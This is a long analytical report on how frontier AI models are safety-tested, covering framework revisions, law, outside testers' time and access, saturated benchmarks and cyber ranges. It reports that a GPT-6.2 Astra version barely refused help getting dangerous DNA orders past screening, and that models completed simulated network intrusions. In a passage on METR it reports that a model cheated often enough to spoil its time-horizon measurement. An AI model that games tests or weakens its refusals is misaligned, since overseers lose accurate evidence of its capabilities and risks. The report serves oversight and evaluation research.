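Revised rules about triggers and thresholds often omitted numbers that earlier versions had included. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI that speeds up research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" compared with the pace from 2020 to 2024. It later removed the factor of two and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The change makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has crossed that threshold.

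Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines, which are copies of the new policy with every edit marked. It did so for five of its seven revisions but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu counted 86 material changes in that revision, and Anthropic clearly identified 28 of them in its account. It did not mention that it had removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

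The percentages depend on how Zhu counted. When he grouped the changes by section of the document, the share that companies had not clearly identified fell from 64% to 49%. AI models did most of the initial coding and all of the reliability checks. Zhu settled the disagreements himself, and no other person coded the texts independently. The models disagreed mainly about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the finding that companies never mentioned about 30% of their changes is more reliable than the 64% figure. A weaker promise does not necessarily reduce safety, since a company may drop a test that is no longer useful.

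*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what twelve frameworks promise against 65 criteria, many of which came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The median for risk treatment, which includes continuous monitoring as well as safeguards and security, was 21%.

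Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company that tests carefully but writes little about it would get a low score. But they also found that phrases such as "as appropriate" often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. A deadline for testing is one of the easier commitments to state precisely.

### What the law adds

The European Union has the most detailed rules on timing. Companies can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and another if they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds. They also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, based for example on elapsed time, training compute, stages of development or the compute used to run a model. For their most capable models on the market,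 they must send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

If a company replaces its best model after 75 days, the old model may never reach its six-month update, so most of its assessment has to happen before release. The Code also expects qualified outside evaluators to test these models, but allows exceptions, for example when a company cannot find any.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but a company that used none can comply by saying so. Developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models they never release. These summaries are due every three months unless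 the company specifies another reasonable schedule.

SB 53 also makes a company's own framework enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises a test every six months and waits seven has clearly broken that promise, but one that promises a test after a "meaningful" change can always argue that the change was not meaningful. The law may therefore encourage companies to write vaguer rules.

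If a company materially changes its framework, California's SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The EU Code asks signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year and explain how and why they changed them. Zhu argues that neither duty goes far enough, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing the individual promises it has weakened. In the revisions he compared, companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards. One group had three revisions and the other had five, which is too few to show much about the law's effect. But his proposed remedy, a list of every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the framework, would take a company little work.

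New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also writes safety frameworks into law. The only federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Trump called it "morally binding" and it relies on the industry to regulate itself. A company that ignored the auditor would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

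### Fixed or flexible triggers

Developers have a reasonable case for flexibility. Nobody has a good common measure of progress across pre-training, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so any fixed multiple is partly arbitrary. A strict calendar can also force a safety team to reassess a model that has barely changed while a much more capable one is waiting. Stelling and colleagues criticise discretionary language but accept that it may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain.

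Anthropic also argues that some of its old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, because a careful company that fell behind would have less influence on safety. This argument is stronger against promising to pause than against promising to test, because a company that pauses can lose its position in the market, while testing every few months mainly takes staff time and compute. GovAI's researchers reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 at first, although they stress that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

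Critics reply that flexible rules give outsiders nothing to hold a company to. Thezvi calls version 3.0 a plan, not a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. In an earlier post, he credits the company with announcing the change openly and in advance, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, thinks that making such specific commitments was a mistake.

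A company could combine the two approaches by setting a maximum interval while remaining free to test sooner. Anthropic's version 2.2 did this by letting the official in charge add assessments but not waive required ones. The arithmetic above suggests that such a limit should now be shorter than six months, or at least apply to every release and every model that employees begin to use.

Both companies proposed new triggers on 30 November 2026. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on capability limits and show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman would set these limits partly by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier when he published its models' perplexity figures. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει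 όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot verify these figures because the figures come from OpenAI's internal code.

A trigger based only on perplexity would have the same main weakness as the compute multiples. If developers had agreed to retest each time log-perplexity fell by 0.05, they would have had to run about three tests between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, going by OpenAI's figures, probably all in 2026. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, and those would have to catch gains from reasoning.

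In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlines legislation that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, companies would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. They would then have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

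A wait of that length would take up most or all of the 75 days between OpenAI's last two flagship releases, so it would slow the loop as well as give testers time. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait. Asianet Newsable also reports that Amodei thinks voluntary action will not be enough and that the requirements must eventually bind every frontier developer. Lawmakers would then have to define "significantly more capable", the same problem the fourfold and sixfold rules were meant to solve.

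## What outside testers can do in the weeks before a release

Developers run most safety tests themselves but often invite outside organisations to test a model shortly before release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) expects these assessments to confirm developers' safety claims and add expertise. Outside testers can find a serious problem within days, but they rarely have enough time or access to rule out others.

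### SecureBio's three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI gave several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra to SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats. The versions came from the same checkpoint but had different safeguards. In the version for customers, the model has learned to refuse dangerous requests, and separate classifiers also block them. In one of the test versions, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers and left only the learned refusals. Another, which testers call "railfree", had neither safeguard.

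One of SecureBio's tests measures whether an AI agent can get an order for a dangerous DNA sequence past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Earlier OpenAI models refused every request on this test, even with their classifiers off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the new model refused only 2.1% of requests with its classifiers off. Sometimes it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and continued, but its help could still have worked for a dangerous sequence.

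SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on Friday 30 October. A week later it received updated versions of the model, and the one without classifiers now refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on Friday 13 November, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday.

The gap mattered because someone might find a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers, and because OpenAI can switch the classifiers off for customers it trusts. In either case, the learned refusals would be the only protection left. The gap would not have helped an ordinary customer, because every version with full safeguards refused all the requests. A tester who had only the customer version would therefore have missed the problem.

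The case is good evidence that an outside team can catch a fault in a few days if it already has the right test, though OpenAI might have found the gap by itself. SecureBio knew how earlier models had behaved, so it easily noticed a fall from 100% to 2.1%. It would probably have needed much longer to find a danger it had no test for.

SecureBio also had to test the updated model, since a developer's fix can fail or cause a new problem. But a perfect score is weaker evidence the second time, because the developer may have trained the model on that failure. SecureBio forbids companies from training on its tests, keeps some tasks secret and reports only overall scores. A technical barrier would offer more assurance than a contract. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, tested Google's Gemini with prompts that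 Google could not see.

SecureBio had five working days between receiving the updated versions and delivering its report, which left OpenAI one working day before the release. If those versions had also failed, OpenAI would have needed an earlier warning or a later launch date.

### How long testers get

The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most outside evaluations, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The few periods that testers and developers have made public are all shorter:

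| Model | Tester | Time with the model | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Outside evaluators | 1 week | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research, AI Security Institute | A week or less | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | SecureBio | 26 October to 13 November, when it reported | 15 |

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI supplied but gives no dates. METR's study of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, but it was about how fast the company does research, and no launch depended on it.

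Four cases are too few to show whether the periods are getting shorter, but testers have complained for some time that they are. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models. People familiar with the process said testers had been given six months with GPT-4, and one said testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation and other improvements had made its testing faster. In July 2026, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers again said they were getting days instead of weeks.

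OpenAI's reply is reasonable for existing tests, since a computer can run thousands of questions overnight, but less convincing for tests that nobody has written yet. Charnock and colleagues find that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat tests that went wrong, so they mostly catch obvious problems.

SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, which was enough time for four tests of biological knowledge, two sets of longer tasks and about 22 hours of conversation between the model and three experts. But it did not systematically try to jailbreak the model, and said it was uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards.

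### What else limits a short assessment

Testers also told Axios that several teams often have to share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use. Suppose four teams share a cap of 20 runs an hour, and each run is one attempt at a task. In five days of continuous testing, each team gets 600 runs. A test with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each takes 1,000 runs, or more than eight days, and a fault in the test software could force the team to start again. If the model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts on average, a team that used all 600 runs on that task would have a 45% chance of seeing a success.

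Money also limits what outside testers can do, because long tests use a lot of compute and harder ones are expensive to build. The EU's Code expects developers to let outside evaluators use their models for free (Fortune, 2026), but the testers still have to pay their staff.

Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to measure what it could do for someone who got past its refusals. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI had switched off the filters around the model, but the model still refused most tasks in a protein-design test, so SecureBio could conclude little from the few that remained. OpenAI later supplied a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, called "railfree". According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version meant for launch refused the DNA-screening task, while the railfree version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded. It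 reliably found a known way past a commercial screening program, though the method would be inconvenient in practice.

A model without safeguards is also more dangerous to give to outside testers. After incidents in outside testers' cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI announced a review of how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Stricter conditions make sense, but if the developer and the testers spend a week negotiating them after the launch date is fixed, the testers have one less week to test.

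Outsiders sometimes test a model's safeguards too late to affect its first release. SecureBio ran its main refusal test on GPT-5.6 Sol only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations. The model refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best models refuse over 90%. The limited release reduced the danger, and OpenAI could still use the result before releasing the model more widely.

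Developers also keep changing a model while outsiders test it. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier checkpoints than the ones it released, and OpenAI answered that the two were basically identical. Charnock and colleagues warn that longer testing periods can make this problem worse, because a model may change significantly in 20 business days. SecureBio received several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and had to rely on OpenAI's description of which one was representative of the launch version. It mainly reported on that checkpoint. Testers could check such a claim by repeating a few tests on the released model.

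### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside testers, called AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Put questions to the model, read its reasoning and use versions without safeguards | Topics left out of training, the model's standing instructions, its safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
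| AL2 | Train the model further and see the probabilities it gives to tokens | How the company ran its internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Inspect and change the calculations inside the model | Detailed contents of the training data and full reports of internal tests | More than 20 business days |

The access to GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio describes matches AL1, except that SecureBio had less time. Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. Suppose a model starts to comply with a forbidden request once in 500 attempts. A tester who can only ask questions needs about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this happen. If the developer also reveals the token probabilities, the tester may need only one attempt to see that there is a small chance of a compliant opening. Token probabilities help much less with a long task, where success depends on thousands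 of tokens.

Further training can also bring out abilities that a model hides or rarely uses. Outsiders could use token probabilities to work out trade secrets such as a model's size, but Charnock and colleagues think that companies can offer AL2 now, because existing technical and legal protections make that risk small. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside testers who had tried full AL3 access on a closed commercial model. They based the levels on what companies had made public, so some testers may have had more access than that.

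### Testing by permission

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that most of these limits exist because companies give outsiders access to unreleased models voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies. A tester who complains about a week-long assessment may get less than a week next time.

Under its agreement with METR, OpenAI had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication and could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR (2026) says that the review was meant only to protect secrets and that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the assessment as robust formal oversight.

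METR also depended on OpenAI for some of its evidence. It had a version of the model without guardrails and could read its unedited reasoning, but the model cheated so often that METR could not measure its time horizon reliably. The 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR still concluded, and may well be right, that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. It based this on the general trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

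Moving testers into the company would not automatically solve this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an embedded evaluator could lose independence if the developer controls its access, notes or records too tightly.

Testing organisations have tried to agree on minimum conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, which includes SecureBio, published a standard, AEF-1, in 2025. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), under this standard testers must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and should ideally be able to examine its internal workings. They also need enough compute to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results.

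SecureBio applies the standard by reporting who paid for an assessment, which versions it tested and when it had access. A reader can therefore see that the assessment of GPT-5.5 took eight days and give it less weight than a longer one. SecureBio refuses funding that depends on the results. Companies may ask it to remove confidential information from a public report, but they may not remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio thinks it had too little access to judge a risk, it says so.

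OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also asks assessors to disclose the system they tested, their methods and the resources they had. Developers and testers seem to agree on much of what a good report should contain. Their interests conflict more over time and access, which burden the developer more than disclosure does.

AEF-1 cannot make a developer give testers access. Adan and colleagues point out that it assesses a particular evaluation and assumes the tester has enough access to carry it out. They add that independent testers must be able to continue from one model to the next without anyone else's approval. Compliance is also partly self-assessed, since SecureBio helped write the standard and reviews its own work against it.

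Even government institutes can depend on others to run the models they test. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of these institutes and found that the institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and impersonation for one test, but no published account describes it running a model, and it may not have been able to repeat the test itself.

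### When an earlier model's results are enough

Twenty business days for every update would be hard to fit into the release schedules of late 2026. Developers could reply that a short assessment is enough when a new model differs little from one that outsiders have already tested. Charnock and colleagues partly agree. They suggest that AL1 might suit a minor update, but even then they allow 20 business days.

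GPT-6.2 Astra is a good test of this argument. It scored about 61% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. That was roughly three percentage points, or about ten questions, higher than GPT-6 Astra's score. It also did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on a test about dangerous human pathogens, but worse on two other biology tests. On the DNA-screening task, its railfree version scored 69.8%, while the earlier model's scored 72.8%.

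GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities were about what one would have predicted from GPT-6 Astra's. But one would also have expected it to refuse every request on the DNA-screening test with its classifiers off, and the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none.

An earlier model's results are a better guide to a new model's abilities than to its safeguards. Developers teach refusals in post-training, and a change meant to make a model more helpful can accidentally weaken them. Outside testers should repeat the safeguard tests on every release, even when nobody expects the model to be more capable. SecureBio's experience suggests that a prepared team can do much of this in a week.

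Abilities can also change sharply between releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only 69 days after GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra found and exploited several previously unknown software flaws that Sol had not identified, some of them in widely used software and mobile systems. Its successful attempts cost substantially less than Sol's at the same price per token. A tester who relied on Sol's results would have badly underestimated Astra.

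A model's name and the time since the last release don't reliably show how much has changed, and outside testers often don't know how the developer trained the new model or its predecessor. They can partly make up for this by giving both models the same tests, with the same tools and number of attempts. If the results are close, they can spend the rest of a short assessment on safeguards and on any skill the developer has been training. If the results differ a lot, they need more time.

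This shortcut works only if testers got a reliable result for the older model. METR had no reliable time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, so finding that a successor performs about as well as Sol would tell testers little about how long a task the successor can complete.

The older model must also have been well below the level at which the developer would act. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards at a score of 70. A rise from 50 to 53 would not matter much, but a rise from 68 to 71 would cross the threshold. Because small rises add up over several releases, testers should compare a new model with the last one that had a full assessment, as Anthropic's old policy required.

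## Why tests stop telling models apart and what harder tests cost

Developers can compare a new model with an earlier one only if the test distinguishes between them. By late 2026, the best models had saturated many of the tests developers relied on in 2024 and 2025. Harder replacements take months to build, and OpenAI's models solved one of the hardest the first time anyone used it.

### What a pass and a failure can show

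Many dangerous-capability evaluations test only one of the things a person would need to cause harm. To grow a virus, for example, a person has to know which materials to use and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. A model that cannot answer questions about this, even with good elicitation, is unlikely to be much help to a novice, so the developer has a sound reason to think the danger is absent. If the model passes, the developer no longer has that reason, but the result does not show that the danger is present. The novice would also need equipment, money and hands-on skill, which the questions do not measure.

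A model may fail a test for reasons other than lacking the skill being tested. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck among the ordinary computers on the network.

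Models began to pass biology tests early. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a set of more than 280 open-ended questions on which experts, mostly biologists with PhDs, scored 38%. Models beat that score in early 2024 and were about 60% above it by 2025. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping people make biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them but could no longer clearly rule it out. That July, OpenAI also treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it met the threshold.

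Cybersecurity followed in February 2026, when OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in that category, again as a precaution. In August, while still testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and in September it classified the model as Critical.

Tests of how well models do AI research lost their value at about the same time. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of this ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Employees see the model doing real research, which no benchmark reproduces well, but 16 people is a small group, and they work for the company that wants to release the model.

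Precautionary classification is a sensible way to decide whether to add safeguards. Its drawback for the developer is that the safeguards hinder legitimate biologists and security researchers. But it does not rank models. If a developer treats three models in a row as High because it could not rule out the danger, the third could be slightly more dangerous than the first or ten times more dangerous and still have the same label. OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so in cybersecurity the label can't rise again.

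### How long hard benchmarks lasted

| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | August 2024 | 33% | 81% in November 2025 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | July 2025 | about 5% | 98% in September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games the player must work out without instructions) | March 2026 | 0.5% | 99.9% in September 2026 |

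These benchmarks went from hard to nearly saturated in six to fifteen months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, similarly warns that tests meant to stay hard for years are saturated in months.

The launch scores and later scores are not fully comparable. FrontierMath Tier 4 had 50 problems at launch. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, later found errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath, and in June 2026 it published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. For the ARC-AGI-3 score, the model used OpenAI-designed software that manages what it keeps in view as it plays. It scored 62.7% with the standard software that the benchmark's organisers use to compare models. ARC-AGI-3 therefore still has room to measure progress, which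 a reader who saw only the 99.9% would miss.

Flawed questions can also cap scores well below 100%. OpenAI reviewed 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4%, or about 82 problems, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best model had already reached 81%. A higher score might mean that a model had seen the expected answers in training, since that could let it pass the faulty checks.

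Replacing old questions with new ones can restore some of a test's ability to tell models apart. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. OpenAI also used a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, on which the model scored 39.0%. This version can still measure improvement, at least until its flaws are old enough to appear in training data.

A model can also saturate some tests in a subject but not others. In one group of short tests, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra reached 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evading detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%. Averaging the three results would hide that evasion is the only one of these skills on which a later model could still score higher.

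David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that its agents had surpassed every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks, with some additional training and human expertise. He called the benchmarks useless. Armadin sells attack testing, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but the results from OpenAI and Irregular are consistent with it. He wants new tests to measure longer attacks and how much effort or money each one takes.

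### AISI's simulated networks

AISI has built several such tests, which it calls cyber ranges. Each is a simulated computer network that a model has to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model had completed it before Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

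| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | April | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
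| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

The results for May come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a range that no model had completed before, which shows how much a model can change without a new name. But ten attempts are too few to measure the size of that change. If the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as 3 versus 6 completions would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Ten attempts are also too few to rank Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher average score on the hardest of AISI's shorter tasks, 71.4% to 68.6%.

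AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls it the institute's hardest range so far. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no planted way in for models to find. A model starts with no login details and has to take control of the research department's computers by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password.

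AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The two Astra models succeeded in every run they finished; one run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

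The range was easier than AISI intended. A fault in the router's settings let the models pose as computers already inside the network and skip the outer servers. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation, and nobody was watching for intruders. The models' own safeguards against cyberattacks were off too.

AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. That is a fair description of what the models could do on the same network with better tools, a larger budget or a person guiding them. It applies less clearly to a company with an alert security team, because GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on evading detection in Irregular's tests. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the test's design,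 said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he thought the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks on their own.

Zero Energy was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol and too easy for GPT-6 Astra, so its completion rate never separated two strong models. The time and cost of each run still can. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

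### Why a few long tasks prove little

METR's time horizons, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, also depend on a supply of hard tasks. METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or more.

Suppose a model solves all five. If its true success rate on tasks of this kind is p, and the tasks are independent, the chance of five successes is p⁵. This chance stays above 5% as long as p is above 0.05^(1/5), or 55%. At the usual one-sided 95% confidence level, a perfect score is therefore compatible with a model that fails almost half of such tasks. The same formula works for any number of tasks:

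| Number of tasks, all solved | Lowest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 (METR's tasks of 16 hours or more) | 55% |
| 6 (AISI's short-form cyber tasks of 8 hours or more) | 61% |
| 31 (METR's tasks of 8 hours or more) | 91% |
| 59 | 95% |

The problem is just as serious when a model fails. Zero successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, which would be alarming if the task were a serious attack. A handful of long tasks therefore gives only weak evidence of either danger or safety.

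Repeating the same tasks adds only limited information about a model's ability. METR ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, so five tasks would give about 40 results. If all were successes, they would show that the model solves those five tasks very reliably, but not how well it would do on other tasks METR might have chosen.

METR's method has another difficulty when a model still solves most of the longest tasks. The fitted curve then falls to 50% beyond those tasks, where its shape depends on an assumption instead of data. METR therefore considers values above 16 hours unreliable.

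AISI has kept its own horizons measurable by limiting each attempt at its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. Even with it, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth too after AISI lifted the limit. The limit keeps models comparable over the years, but a serious attacker wouldn't be bound by it. On its cyber ranges, AISI gives models up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and expects they would do better with more. Judging how dangerous a model is requires results without the low limit, which the saturated tasks can't provide.

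### What harder tests cost

Running a single long test can be cheap. At the median price per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000. AISI's main expense was the five months its staff and their partners spent building the network. A large collection of long tasks would cost much more to run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, at about $2.30 per million. At that rate, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, with 100 million tokens per attempt, would cost $230,000, and the developer would have to pay again for the next model.

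Testers also need to know how long a task takes people. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It has few timings for the six longest tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that a model's horizon can differ by a large factor depending on the subject of the tasks and on which people testers compare it with.

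If a team wants 30 new tasks of 16 hours each and has three experts complete each one at $100 an hour, timing the tasks costs $144,000, not counting failed attempts or writing the tasks. If each task takes a month of working time, or 167 hours, the cost rises to $1.5 million. Each expert also needs at least a month, while OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days.

A model may have read about any published software flaw during training, so testers would like to build realistic hacking tests from flaws that nobody has disclosed. These cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, so the 59 tasks needed to establish a 95% success rate would cost about $3 million to $6 million. Testers who keep a flaw secret also leave the software's users exposed, but if they report it, it will soon be public and the test will lose its value.

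### The novice biology trial

The most expensive tests measure whether a model helps people do something, so they need human participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without active safety classifiers.

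From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core of the process was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Participants were given only the goal of each task, so they had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

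Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). At growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant.

The participants' records help explain why the models made so little difference. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People with AI still got further on average, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

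This is only partly reassuring about mid-2025 models. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut completion by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers would have needed at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% with the same kind of statistical test. Even with the 153 people they recruited, the study would have taken almost 24,000 hours of laboratory time if everyone had attended every session.

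The results of earlier written tests had been much more worrying. AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, and those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing workable ones compared with people who had only the internet. Carrying out instructions is a different skill from writing them, and it is the one a novice would need and the one Hong and colleagues tested. Without their trial, a developer might have relied on written results to judge what novices could do in a laboratory.

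The trial took eight weeks, but the results appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months after it ended. By then all three companies had released newer leading models. Models that anyone can download had probably also caught up with some of those in the trial, since AISI estimated that they were four to eight months behind the best closed models in late 2025. A developer choosing safeguards for a new model in 2026 could use the trial to judge how far written tests overstate practical help, but could not assume that its own model would help as little as those tested.

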